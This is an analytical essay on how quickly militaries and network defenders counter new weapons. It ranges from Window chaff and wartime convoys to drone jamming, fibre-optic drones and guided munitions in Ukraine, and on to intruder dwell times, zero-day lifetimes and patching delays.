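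Some crews disliked the change. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of the Government of Canada's official history of the air war, quotes the radar operator of an experienced night-fighter crew over Berlin on 23 August. The crew shot down two bombers and agreed the method worked, but didn't like "being mixed up with this mass of other aircraft". The British lost 56 of 727 aircraft that night.

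The Germans later modified their ground radars to cope with the worst of the interference, and fitted fighters with receivers that picked up the bombers' own navigation radar. They also introduced the SN-2, an airborne radar with a longer wavelength, which the strips then in use were the wrong length to jam. The Australian War Memorial's *The battle of Berlin* calls it "window-proof". The SN-2 reached its first units in the autumn and became common early in 1944. The Germans had largely replaced their tactics in about a month, but needed about six months to replace the radar.

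Neither countermeasure removed all of Window's benefit. Berlin was a far more dangerous target than Hamburg, but losses there over the winter were 5.4%, about half the rate in earlier, much smaller campaigns against the city. Between late July and mid-November, 6.6% of bombers came home damaged, compared with 11.5% in the Ruhr campaign. Some of the improvement came from attacking cities with fewer guns, but Window also made the guns less accurate. Fighter pilots could search by eye, but gunners firing at aircraft four miles up in the dark had no good substitute for radar.

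The SN-2's advantage ended because of a navigational mistake. On 13 July 1944 a German crew misread their compass, flew the wrong way and landed at an airfield in Suffolk with a working set. The British then made the strips effective again, nearly a year after Hamburg, with a trivial change to their length. History of War's *Junkers Ju 88 as a night fighter* reports that German night fighters were almost blind again when the bombing campaign resumed.

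#### Tricks that lasted an hour

Window hid individual bombers but not the raid, so the British also tried to mislead the Germans about where the raid was going. On 29 September 1943, German controllers decided that bombers heading for Bochum were attacking Bremen, 120 miles away. They mistook their own fighters' flares over Bremen for British ones and announced that bombs were falling nearby. The British lost only 2.6% of their 352 bombers.

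R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, attributed this more to the shortness of the raid than to the quality of the deception. The Germans worked out the real target, but the bombing had taken less than half an hour and by then few bombers were left to catch. He therefore advised smaller, faster raids. The Government of Canada's history gives loss rates of 0.8%, 2.7% and 1.2% for three such raids in early October, against about 5% for raids by 500 aircraft or more.

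The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the small raids used only the best type of bomber, and weather and distance also affected losses. A fairly small force of the same bombers lost 4.5% on the long flight to Leipzig. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, preferred large raids in any case, because he wanted to destroy each target in as few attacks as possible.

The British next broadcast false orders in German on the fighters' radio frequency, first during the Kassel raid on 22 October. The British and German speakers ended up arguing about which of them was English. The Germans identified Kassel as the target as soon as the first bombs fell, sent 193 fighters there and shot down many of the 43 bombers lost. Such deceptions gained minutes or hours, so attackers could take full advantage of them only if they finished within that time.

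### Convoys off the American coast

The American experience in 1942 was different because the countermeasure already existed. German submarines began sinking ships off the coast of North America on 12 January. The ships mostly sailed alone, and the lights of coastal towns made them easy to see at night. Grouping merchant ships into convoys with armed escorts had been the standard defense against submarines since 1917, and the United States Navy had been escorting convoys in the Atlantic since September 1941.

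Regular convoys along the East Coast began only in mid-May 1942, four months after the first sinking. The submarines then moved to the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, where convoys took even longer to organise. By midsummer they had sunk several hundred ships. The losses were bad enough that *The Battle of the Atlantic*, the British official account, gives January to July 1942 its own chapter.

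Noticing took days, and understanding and devising took almost no time, so nearly all of the delay was in fielding. Part of that delay was unavoidable because the navy had few suitable escorts, and many of its destroyers were protecting troopships or ocean convoys. But its leaders also believed that a weakly escorted convoy was worse than none, which British experience contradicted. Coastal cities were also slow to dim their lights, which required no warships. Historians still disagree about how much of the delay the navy could have avoided.

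### What made adaptation fast or slow

Captured specimens made the most difference when the defenders couldn't otherwise tell how a weapon worked. They ended more than ten weeks of uncertainty about the magnetic mine and let the British jam a radar that had troubled them for months. A specimen would have been much less useful against chlorine, which chemists could identify from its smell and effects, or against submarines off New Jersey. Attackers tend to lose specimens when they use a weapon widely. Germany's first magnetic mines sank out of reach in deeper water, but after aircraft had dropped them for a few nights, one landed on a mudflat.

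Prior research helped defenders counter the torpedo, the mine and the V-1. But a country could know about a weapon and still have no answer to it. Germany had tested chaff without developing a countermeasure, and Britain had invented a magnetic mine without a way to sweep one. Germany's most effective early response to Window, the British version of chaff, was Wild Boar, a tactic that came from a pilot who was trying to solve a different problem.

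Industrial capacity matters when a countermeasure is hard to make. Canadian workshops could produce a rattling pipe in days, but an airborne radar needed scarce parts and skilled workers. Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, said after the war that the British had chosen exactly the right moment for Window. Weapons and Warfare reports that he argued German industry could probably have produced plenty of resistant radars if Window had come earlier, but had almost no spare capacity by July 1943. If he was right, the British delay looks wiser than it did at the time. But Kammhuber had reason to blame the factories, because Window had wrecked the rigid system of ground control he had built.

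The two best-known studies of the subject are mainly about organisation. Finkel argues in *On Flexibility* that armies rely too much on predicting what the enemy will bring, which generally doesn't work, and should prepare to recover from surprises. He looks for flexibility in an army's ideas, its organisation and equipment, and its commanders, and lastly for a fast way to spread lessons. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt Innovate and Adapt Some More* calls this last element "horizontal dissemination", meaning that one unit's discovery reaches the units beside it.

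*Military Adaptation in War* (Murray, 2009) is more pessimistic, finding that most armed forces try to make the war fit their earlier ideas and adapt only after heavy losses. Murray sees an inherent conflict between the obedience and discipline that armies need and the willingness to question what one has been told that adaptation needs. A review of the later book of the same name adds that armies often adjust their tactics but still fail at the level of campaigns and strategy. Ryan (2025) sees the same bureaucratic inertia in Western, Russian and Chinese forces.

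The cases support both authors to some extent. Moving the guns to the coast in July 1944 required a commander willing to overturn a plan in the middle of a battle, but no new invention. The American navy's slow adoption of convoys resembles Murray's account of armies defending their earlier ideas. But his claim that adaptation follows great losses doesn't fit the torpedo well, because the Canadians started work on their noisemaker during the first battle. They had expected the weapon and had an inexpensive countermeasure, so nobody had to admit a mistake or give up much to adopt it.

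The most consistent pattern is that changes in tactics take days or weeks, while complicated equipment takes months. In the 1940s, that pace depended largely on factories. Equipment changes can be faster when a side can rewrite software or swap cheap parts, as in Ukraine.

### The cases that are missing

These six weapons are a poor sample. People remember them because they were dramatic, because somebody found a countermeasure, or both. An army that loses before it adapts leaves no countermeasure for historians to date. The winning side also writes more of the surviving official histories. In four of the six cases, the side that had to adapt won the war. The exceptions are Germany's responses to tanks and to Window.

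France in 1940 is the clearest missing case. The German attack began on 10 May, and the armistice came 43 days later. By early June the French had started to adapt by turning villages and woods into separate strongpoints, which kept firing after German tanks had driven past. For a few days the Germans found it much harder to advance. But France had already lost many of its best divisions and most of its British support, so it didn't have enough troops to back up the new line. The French adaptation lag would be more than six weeks, by an unknown amount.

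When an army collapses before it can answer a new weapon, statisticians call the case censored, because the observation stops before the event. Leaving out censored cases makes adaptation look faster than it is, and can make armies seem to have more time than they do. Suppose ten armies face a new weapon, each needs six months to answer it, and four collapse in the second month. The other six adapt in six months, and a historian who studies only those will conclude that armies have six months to adapt, although four of the ten had less than two.

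Lists of surprise weapons are also biased in the other direction, because a weapon that fails at once seldom becomes famous. Between November 1944 and April 1945, Japan released more than 9,000 balloons carrying bombs across the Pacific, and they killed six people in the United States. Few lists include them. A full list would contain many more weapons that gave a very brief advantage or none, as well as a few that gave a long one, such as the atomic bomb, on which the United States had a four-year monopoly.

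Finkel partly addresses the problem by comparing armies that recovered with armies that recovered slowly or not at all, such as France's in 1940. That helps show what separates the two groups, but not how common each one is, because he chose the cases in both. Murray's finding that armies adapt after great losses is similarly limited, because it applies only to armies that can survive the losses. The British could lose 27 ships to mines in a month and keep importing food while Wood's team worked on the fuse. French soldiers were learning quickly in June 1940, but France didn't have as much time to adapt.

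## How fast drones and jamming answer each other in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, a new drone, radio or guided shell often loses much of its advantage within weeks or months, generally sooner than new equipment did in the World Wars. But some abilities have lasted through many generations of the equipment that provides them. By early 2024, Russia was using drones that jamming can't stop, and Ukraine still had only partial countermeasures in October 2026.

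### How jamming stops a drone

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. One radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another carries the video back.

A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequencies. If the noise is strong enough, the drone can't pick out the pilot's commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, which helps the defender. If the two transmitters are equally powerful, a drone 5 km from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer receives the jammer's signal 2,500 times more strongly than the pilot's. Pilots therefore tend to lose control during the final approach, when steering matters most.

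Larger drones and many guided shells also use GPS satellites to find their position. A jammer can drown out the satellite signals, or imitate them so that the weapon miscalculates its position, which is called spoofing. Soldiers call all of these methods, along with intercepting the enemy's signals, electronic warfare. The Economist's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) cites a senior Ukrainian officer who blamed electronic attack for about half of Ukraine's drone losses, which then reached 10,000 in some months.

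Jamming also causes problems for the side that does it. A powerful jammer is easy to locate and attack, so Russia moved many of its best ones away from the front, which left gaps. Two days into the 2022 invasion, Russia had to reduce its jamming because it was disrupting Russian communications.

### From new frequencies to fibre-optic cable

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* follows the contest between drones and jammers up to June 2026, using interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, manufacturers, officials and other specialists. In 2023 most FPV drones used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, so a jammer that covered both could stop many of them. Drone makers then moved to other frequencies, and by 2025 their drones operated anywhere from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Covering that range takes many more jammers, and Molloy found there still weren't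 enough along the front.

Drone makers also changed how their drones send video. An enemy could watch the older analogue video by tuning a receiver to the right frequency, and see where the drone was heading. Newer drones send digital video and hop between frequencies, which makes the video harder to intercept.

A fibre-optic drone is connected to its operator by a glass fibre about as thin as a hair, which unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries both commands and video. Because there is no radio link, jamming can't affect it, and it can fly into basements and tunnels where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal.

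The idea of fibre-optic drones existed well before their mass use. A manufacturer told Molloy that it had built one in Ukraine in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, reported that Russian forces were using them, though 404 Media (2026) dates the first Russian use to 2023. A week after his report, Ukrainians had made their own. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, writes that the drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukraine's surprise incursion into Russia's Kursk region.

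Ukraine could copy the fibre-optic drone quickly but took much longer to produce enough of them. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), Russia's mass adoption of these drones surprised Ukraine, and in January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said his side was still "catching up". In September, Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using, up from about a fifth.

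Russia's adoption was uneven too. In October 2025 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed that the Russians there still relied mainly on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. By May 2026 a Ukrainian drone operator in the same region put the fibre-optic share at 90%, Gwara Media (2026) reported. Each account comes from a single unit, so the actual change may have been smaller.

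The cable has drawbacks. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the fibre snags on branches. In the woods of Kursk the drones had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. The range has improved. A typical drone could fly 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and a few months later the reported range was 40 to 50 km.

Defenders have been slow to find a better defense against fiber-optic drones than shotguns. In August 2025, a year after the drones were first used on a large scale, Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that no countermeasure worked on a large scale. Soldiers who spotted a passing cable sometimes cut it with scissors. Ukrainian troops later began stretching rotating barbed wire across the drones' routes. A drone leaves its cable on the ground behind it, so the turning barbs can catch and break the cable, as Militarnyi's *Russians Discover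 Ukrainian Solution to Fiber-Optic Drones* describes.

UNITED24 Media reported that in May 2026 Ukraine presented a gun turret that finds and tracks drones by itself and fires when an operator confirms the target. Chapple reported in *'Smart Barbed Wire'* on 1 October that Ukraine was using a fence-like device that snags and cuts drones' cables. Fences and turrets protect particular roads and positions, so they probably remove only a small part of the drones' advantage along a front of about 700 miles.

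### How long one cycle takes

Several analysts have estimated how quickly the two sides adapt. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) gives a figure for each year of the war. The think tank CEPA reports an estimate made in summer 2025 by Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute gave two more in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, his written statement to a US congressional committee in March 2024.

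| Source | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Strategist, for 2022 | How long new technology stayed in service | About 7 months |
| The Strategist, for 2023 | Same | 5 to 6 months |
| The Strategist, for 2024 | Same | 3 to 4 months |
| The Strategist, for early 2025 | Same | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Bendett, 2025 | Time to develop new drones and defences | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Patt, 2024 | Time before a radio needs reprogramming or replacing | About 3 months |
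| Patt, 2024 | Time a new weapon stays at its best | About 2 weeks |
| Molloy, to mid-2026 | Time to make major changes to long-range drones | 4 to 6 weeks |

Most of these numbers are estimates by practitioners or by analysts who talk to them. The pace is probably measured in weeks and months, since people with different jobs agree on that. But The Strategist gives no source for its series, and Bendett and Patt give no checkable data for their figures.

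The figures also measure different things. Time in service can be shorter than the enemy's adaptation lag, because a unit may replace a radio that still works when a better one becomes available. It can also be longer, because a unit with nothing better may keep flying a drone that the enemy often jams. A weapon that is at its best for two weeks may remain quite useful for months.

If we take The Strategist's series at face value, the time in service halved about once a year, from roughly 30 weeks in 2022 to about five in early 2025. Molloy's later interviews don't clearly show it getting shorter. One participant said changes happened every week, but major changes to long-range drones still took four to six weeks. Those drones develop more slowly than FPV drones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

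A short development cycle doesn't guarantee quick fielding. The head of a Ukrainian volunteer organisation told The Strategist that the organisation invented a mobile repair workshop for drones in early 2023, then waited nine months for a certificate, although it had written the certification criteria itself. According to Patt, Ukrainian units with their own programmers flew drones with an "efficiency" of about 50%, while those that depended on companies to change the software struggled to reach 20%. Better units may be more likely to have programmers, so the programmers probably don't account for the whole difference.

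### How quickly the Excalibur shell lost its accuracy

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. It is one of the few weapons in this war with published hit rates, but those rates lead to very different estimates of how long its advantage lasted.

Patt told Congress that Excalibur hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6% after six weeks, because Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. That is a half-life of about 12 days.

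Ukrainian military assessments show a slower decline. They covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, according to Kyiv Post's summary of a New York Times report. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, while the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

| Measure | Change | Period | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt's hit rate | 70% to 6% | 6 weeks | 12 days |
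| Ukrainian hit rate | 55% to 6% | 7 months | 2.2 months |
| Ukrainian cost per hit | $300,000 to $1.9 million | 7 months | 2.6 months |

(For the last row, the half-life is the time in which the number of hits per dollar falls by half.)

Patt's starting point seems to be wrong for Ukraine as a whole. Ukrainian gunners started using Excalibur early in the war, so a collapse in its hit rate within six weeks of first use would have come well before January 2023, when it was still hitting about half its targets. In a footnote, Patt credits the example to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, but doesn't name a document or say how many shells the example covers. In comments reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the defence analyst Konrad Muzyka agreed that the hit rate fell to 6%, but thought that it was never as high as 70% and that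 the Russians took several months to adapt.

Patt's account may still be accurate for some gun crews. The Economist reported that Excalibur suddenly began to fail in March 2023, and that weeks then passed without a successful hit. Sudden local failures at different times can look like a slow decline in the national average. Suppose the hit rate drops overnight from 55% to 6% on each of three equally active fronts, on the first in March, the second in May and the third in July. The average then falls from 55% to 39%, to 22% and finally to 6%. Its half-life is a month or two, even though no crew experienced a gradual decline. Both sets of figures could be roughly right if Russia's jammers arrived at different times in different places.

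The Ukrainian data also have problems. The Washington Post, which obtained the assessments, reported that Ukraine fired far fewer shells later in the period and that nobody observed where many of them landed. The hit rates and costs also don't quite match. At the lowest reported rate, one hit in 19 shells, a cost of $1.9 million per hit implies a price of $100,000 per shell, close to what the US Army paid. But at that price, $300,000 per hit means one hit in three shells, well below the 55% reported for January. The two measures may cover different shells or use different definitions of a hit.

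Even accurate hit rates don't directly give the half-life of Excalibur's advantage, because unguided shells sometimes hit too. If unguided shells would have hit 3% of the same targets, Excalibur's advantage fell from 52 percentage points to 3, and its half-life was about 1.7 months rather than 2.2. The 3% is illustrative, because the assessments as reported don't include a comparison with unguided shells.

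Jamming may not explain the whole decline. Kyiv Post says crews may have entered poor coordinates or skipped steps when programming the shells. Guided shells from other countries also became less accurate, including some that don't use GPS, and The Washington Post found no explanation. The Economist thought Russia had more likely disrupted Excalibur's radar fuse, which controls when the shell explodes, than its GPS guidance. In the same article, published in July 2023, a Western official said Excalibur was hitting its targets again. But Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* gives the Ukrainian figure for that month as 7%.

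The best-supported half-life for Excalibur is roughly two months across the front, though a couple of weeks is plausible for an individual crew. Neither figure applies to guided weapons in general. JDAMs, which are GPS-guided bombs dropped from aircraft, arrived in February 2023 and became less accurate within weeks. The United States supplied an improved version in May, Russia increased its jamming, and accuracy reached its lowest point in July. Even so, more than 60% of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year. A smaller American bomb, the GBU-39, arrived in November 2023 and hit nearly 90% of its targets in assessments that ran until April 2024. Its advantage hardly declined for months, although a ground-launched version failed.

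### Fog at Pokrovsk

Fog, like jamming, can stop a drone. By the autumn of 2025, Russian infantry were attacking mostly on foot, because drones destroyed vehicles too easily. But most Ukrainian drones carried ordinary daylight cameras, which were much less useful in fog. From October, Russian commanders waited for thick fog and then sent vehicles forward. In early November a column drove through the Ukrainian lines near the city of Pokrovsk, and the city's defences collapsed sooner as a result.

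CEPA reports that Ukraine then fitted many more of its drones with thermal cameras. Russian gains along the whole front peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to about four by the end of the month, a half-life of about 11 days. The Russian advantage lasted between two and three months, counted from the first attacks in fog.

The thermal cameras may not have caused much of the decline, although it looks like the result of a very fast adaptation. Russian gains peaked about four weeks after the attack on Pokrovsk, so they were still growing after Ukraine had started changing its cameras. The figures also include ground that Russia took on foot or in clear weather. Russia had about 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded in December, which alone could have slowed its advance. Winter also helps defenders because, as Molloy notes, soldiers and vehicles are easier to see against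 snow and through bare trees.

Thermal cameras also work less well in dense fog, although CEPA writes that they see right through it. Molloy's study, which runs to June 2026, still describes fog as useful for attackers, and one participant recommended waiting for bad weather before attacking. This suggests that Ukraine had not solved the problem by December.

The cameras probably helped, but CEPA doesn't report how many drones had them on any date, or whether Russian gains fell most where the cameras were common. Ukrainian drones already used thermal cameras at night, so Ukraine mainly had to buy and fit more of them, which partly explains how it could respond within weeks.

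### Versions and capabilities

Jamming can defeat one version of a weapon without removing the capability. Russia could make drones that use the 915-megahertz band almost useless by jamming that band, but Ukrainian pilots could change frequency and keep destroying vehicles with cheap remote-controlled aircraft. Small drones cause about 80% of battlefield casualties, by Molloy's figures, even though both sides have tried for years to stop them.

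How long a capability lasts depends on how quickly its owner can replace each version. Suppose the enemy counters every new version eight weeks after it appears. An owner who fields a replacement every six weeks never loses the capability, while one who takes twelve weeks goes without it for four weeks each time. An attacker that keeps producing new versions can therefore keep its advantage for far longer than any one version lasts.

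Fibre-optic drones show that such a capability can go years without a full countermeasure. They have needed longer cables and better spools, but no change in frequency. Ukraine was still switching more of its own drones to fibre two and a half years after Beskrestnov's report, which suggests that Russia had not found a good way to stop them. Ukraine removed much of Russia's relative advantage by copying the weapon, but this did not make its own soldiers safer from Russian drones.

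#### Long-range drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and power stations with large numbers of Shahed or Geran drones, long-range explosive drones that destroy themselves on impact. Each costs about $35,000, far less than the missiles traditionally used to shoot down aircraft. Ukraine needed a cheaper defence and turned to small interceptor drones, which cost between $1,000 and $5,000. A Ukrainian unit first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with a first-person-view (FPV) drone in February 2024, and by early 2026 the army was receiving about 1,500 interceptors a day.

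Together with guns, jamming and fighter aircraft, they brought the share of drones that Ukraine stopped to about 90% in the spring of 2026. Russian factories make more than 6,000 attack drones a month, according to Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026). If Russia launched 6,000 in a month, about 600 would get through at that rate.

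Russia then introduced jet-powered versions. At the start of July 2026, a Ukrainian air force spokesman said the interceptor drones, which fly at up to 300 km/h, couldn't catch them (Euromaidan Press, *Russia's drone barrages slowed in June*). The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, found that the share of drones stopped fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, mainly because of the faster models. The share getting through therefore rose by a third, from 9.9% to 13.2%. The foundation attributes 160 additional hits to this increase.

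Ukraine's own long-range drones have had a similar history. By late 2025 Russia could shoot down the great majority of them around its most important sites, according to a RUSI study described by Euromaidan Press (2025). Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports RUSI's estimate that about 10% of attacking drones reach their targets when they overwhelm or break through the defences. Ukraine responded by choosing less protected targets and launching many more drones. Molloy counts 110 launches in January 2024, rising to 7,000 by March 2026. The campaign continued despite Russia's improved defences, and Ukrainian strikes hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May 2026.

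#### Ballistic missiles against Patriot

Russia's Iskander is a ballistic missile that can manoeuvre during its final descent. Ukraine's main defence against it is the American Patriot system. Press reports in autumn 2025 said the interception rate had fallen from 37% to 6% after Russia apparently modified the missile. RUSI's *Iskander* describes a less dramatic change.

Ukraine intercepted 67 of 179 Iskanders and similar missiles (37%) between June and September, and 14 of 78 Iskanders (18%) from 1 to 24 October. The summer rate was the exception, since Ukraine had stopped only 20 of 128 (16%) in the months before the summer.

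The averages also depend heavily on a few attacks. Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 summer attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in six attacks. It had only six Patriot batteries, so many missiles may have flown towards places with no defence against them. The interception rate could therefore fall because Russia chose different targets, even if the missile had not improved.

RUSI considers three explanations for the decline. The first is a steeper flight path, which would make the missile faster and better able to swerve but shorten its range. The second is better decoys, which would fit reports that Russia had changed the software, though there is no direct evidence of such decoys. The third is larger coordinated attacks, which RUSI finds unconvincing because Ukraine often did better against large groups of missiles.

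The rate rose from 26% in May 2026 to 41% in June. In July it fell back to an average of 28%, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIX* (2026). Ukraine stopped none of the ballistic missiles in an attack on 6 July, which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation sees as a sign of a critical shortage of interceptor missiles. RUSI's *Four Years On* explains that the United States and the Gulf states had used up large numbers of interceptors against Iran.

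#### Strikes behind the front in 2026

The most recent shift is in drone strikes on supply trucks, depots and headquarters about 30 to 200 km behind the front. According to Open Forum's *Ukraine’s drones take the fight to Russia*, Russia seemed to be ahead in these strikes at the start of 2026 because it was controlling its drones through satellites. By 9 April, Bielieskov thought Ukraine had regained the initiative (*Ukraine is winning the drone war with strike campaign behind Russian lines*, 2026).

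Ukraine achieved this partly by buying far more drones. In late April, President Zelensky said the country had already contracted for five times as much of this capability as in all of 2025, the Atlantic Council reported. Some of the new drones also use AI to help find and follow their targets. A drone that can steer itself doesn't need a radio link, which an enemy could jam. In July, RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, judged that Russian jamming had failed to keep up with such drones.

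Russia could still protect its supply routes by shooting the drones down, but it has too few air defence systems and also needs them around refineries and cities. In May the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) judged that Russia's territorial gains were close to zero and that Ukraine had an overall advantage in drones. It also judged that neither army could yet carry out large-scale manoeuvres.

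Nobody can yet give an adaptation lag for these strikes or for fibre-optic drones, because neither side had widely fielded a countermeasure to them in the latest reports. The estimates of a few weeks come mostly from weapons that the other side has already countered, so they leave out the advantages that are lasting longest.

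## How long intruders stay hidden and software flaws stay open

In Ukraine, soldiers usually learn about a new drone soon after the enemy starts using it, but an intruder in a computer network can work for months before anyone notices. Even after defenders find out what happened, the flaw that let the intruder in stays open on each computer until someone installs a fix. A cyber advantage can therefore continue after it is discovered, sometimes for longer than it stayed hidden.

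The time defenders take to discover an intruder in one network needs to be measured separately from the time they take to discover a flaw in software that thousands of networks use. Investigators can't always tell how an intruder got in, so they may catch the intruder without discovering the flaw. Publishing a flaw also doesn't remove intruders who have already used it.

### How long intruders stay hidden

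Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies.

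Kutscher thinks the increase probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. But Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes it largely to the number of espionage and IT-worker cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. A change in the mix of cases can raise the median even if no kind of intruder stays hidden longer than before.

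The long-term trend is also hard to interpret, because the median partly measures how long attackers wanted to hide. Mandiant's median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023. Defenders improved, but ransomware also helped lower the figure, as Google Cloud acknowledged when it announced the 2023 result. Ransomware criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, so they reveal themselves when they are ready. In 2025, attackers informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases.

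Intruders who want to stay hidden can often do so for much longer. Mandiant found that intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers lasting access to equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor. Many organisations keep records of network activity for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they have deleted the evidence of the break-in.

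Even two weeks is a long time for an attacker. An undetected intruder resembles Wirtz's attacker without an opponent. Google Cloud reported in 2024 that Mandiant's teams, which clients hire to test their defences by breaking in, needed five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. Half of the real intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases had at least twice that long.

In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, which carries out the main attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main attack doesn't begin that quickly. In one case, the second group became active about 70 minutes after the first infection.

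### The intruders nobody finds

Mandiant can only measure intrusions that somebody detected and asked it to investigate. Suppose 100 intruders enter networks in a year. Defenders find 40 of them after 10 days and 20 after 100 days, and never find the other 40. The median dwell time is 10 days among the 60 known cases but 100 days among all 100. Leaving out undetected intrusions makes defenders look faster than they are, as does leaving out armies that collapsed before they could adapt.

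Mandiant's sample also has a bias in the other direction. It misses some of the fastest detections, because a company that spots an intruder within an hour often handles it without outside help. It isn't clear which bias is larger for ordinary crime. For a skilled intruder who wants to stay hidden, the 122-day median for espionage is a much better guide than 14 days, though it still excludes spies who were never caught.

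### How long flaws stay secret

The two standard studies of how long zero-days last are old. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of the antivirus company Symantec searched old records of files from 11 million computers for files that researchers later identified as malicious. This showed whether attackers had been using a flaw before anyone disclosed it.

They found 18 such flaws. Attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Most attacks had reached few computers, but Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was an exception.

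*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, examined just over 200 exploits, which are programs or methods that take advantage of a software flaw. The exploits came from a private group that had collected them over 14 years. The study estimates that the flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after they were first discovered. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. These figures fit a half-life of roughly four or five years.

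RAND's average is about eight times as long as Symantec's, partly because RAND counted from when someone first had the exploit and Symantec counted from its first known use. Each use of a flaw gives defenders a chance to notice it. RAND's exploits also belonged to professionals who took care to keep them secret, whereas Symantec's study could count only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed. The National Security Agency's EternalBlue, at about five years, falls between the two averages.

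Newer data mostly show how many zero-days attackers use. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts don't show whether flaws still stay secret as long as they did in 2017, before AI systems began to find them in large numbers.

### What a time-to-exploit of minus seven days means

After a flaw is disclosed, defenders hurry to install the fix while more attackers learn to use the flaw. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack using the flaw, so it is negative when the attack comes first. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, and the company estimates minus seven for 2025.

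If attackers first used one flaw 30 days before its fix came out, another 5 days before, and a third 14 days after, the average time from fix to first attack would be minus seven days. Users of the third program would still have had two weeks to install the fix before anyone attacked.

The average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and the date of the first attack is often an estimate. A few late attacks can also change the average a lot. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports that Mandiant's average for 2023 was five days because Mandiant excluded 15 flaws that attackers had been unusually slow to use, and that including them would have raised it to 47 days.

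Zero-days' growing share of exploited flaws is easier to establish. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary posted on Google's security forum, reports that attackers had used 97 of 138 exploited flaws before defenders had a fix to install. That share, 70%, was up from 62% in 2021 and 2022.

Other estimates of how soon attackers use a flaw seem to contradict each other. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the 71% figure in its title from the security company Rapid7. But *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median gap of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation. It used 1,656 flaws from a catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Nearly half had a gap of more than a year.

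Heaton's gaps are probably too long. CISA began the catalogue in November 2021 and added many old flaws, which automatically received long gaps. CISA may also confirm an attack well after it happened. In recent data, the gaps can instead be too short, because a flaw published in August can't show a year-long gap by September.

The two findings are compatible if attackers go after some flaws immediately and others much later. Even in Heaton's data, 13% of the flaws had confirmed attacks by the day the flaw was published. Defenders therefore have reason to install new fixes quickly, and also to worry about a computer that has lacked a fix for three years.

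### How quickly organisations install fixes

Devising a countermeasure to a software flaw means writing a fix, and fielding it means getting people to install it. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were already using and 107 days to fix flaws with no known attacks. The credit-rating company Moody's based these figures on data from February 2026 about flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

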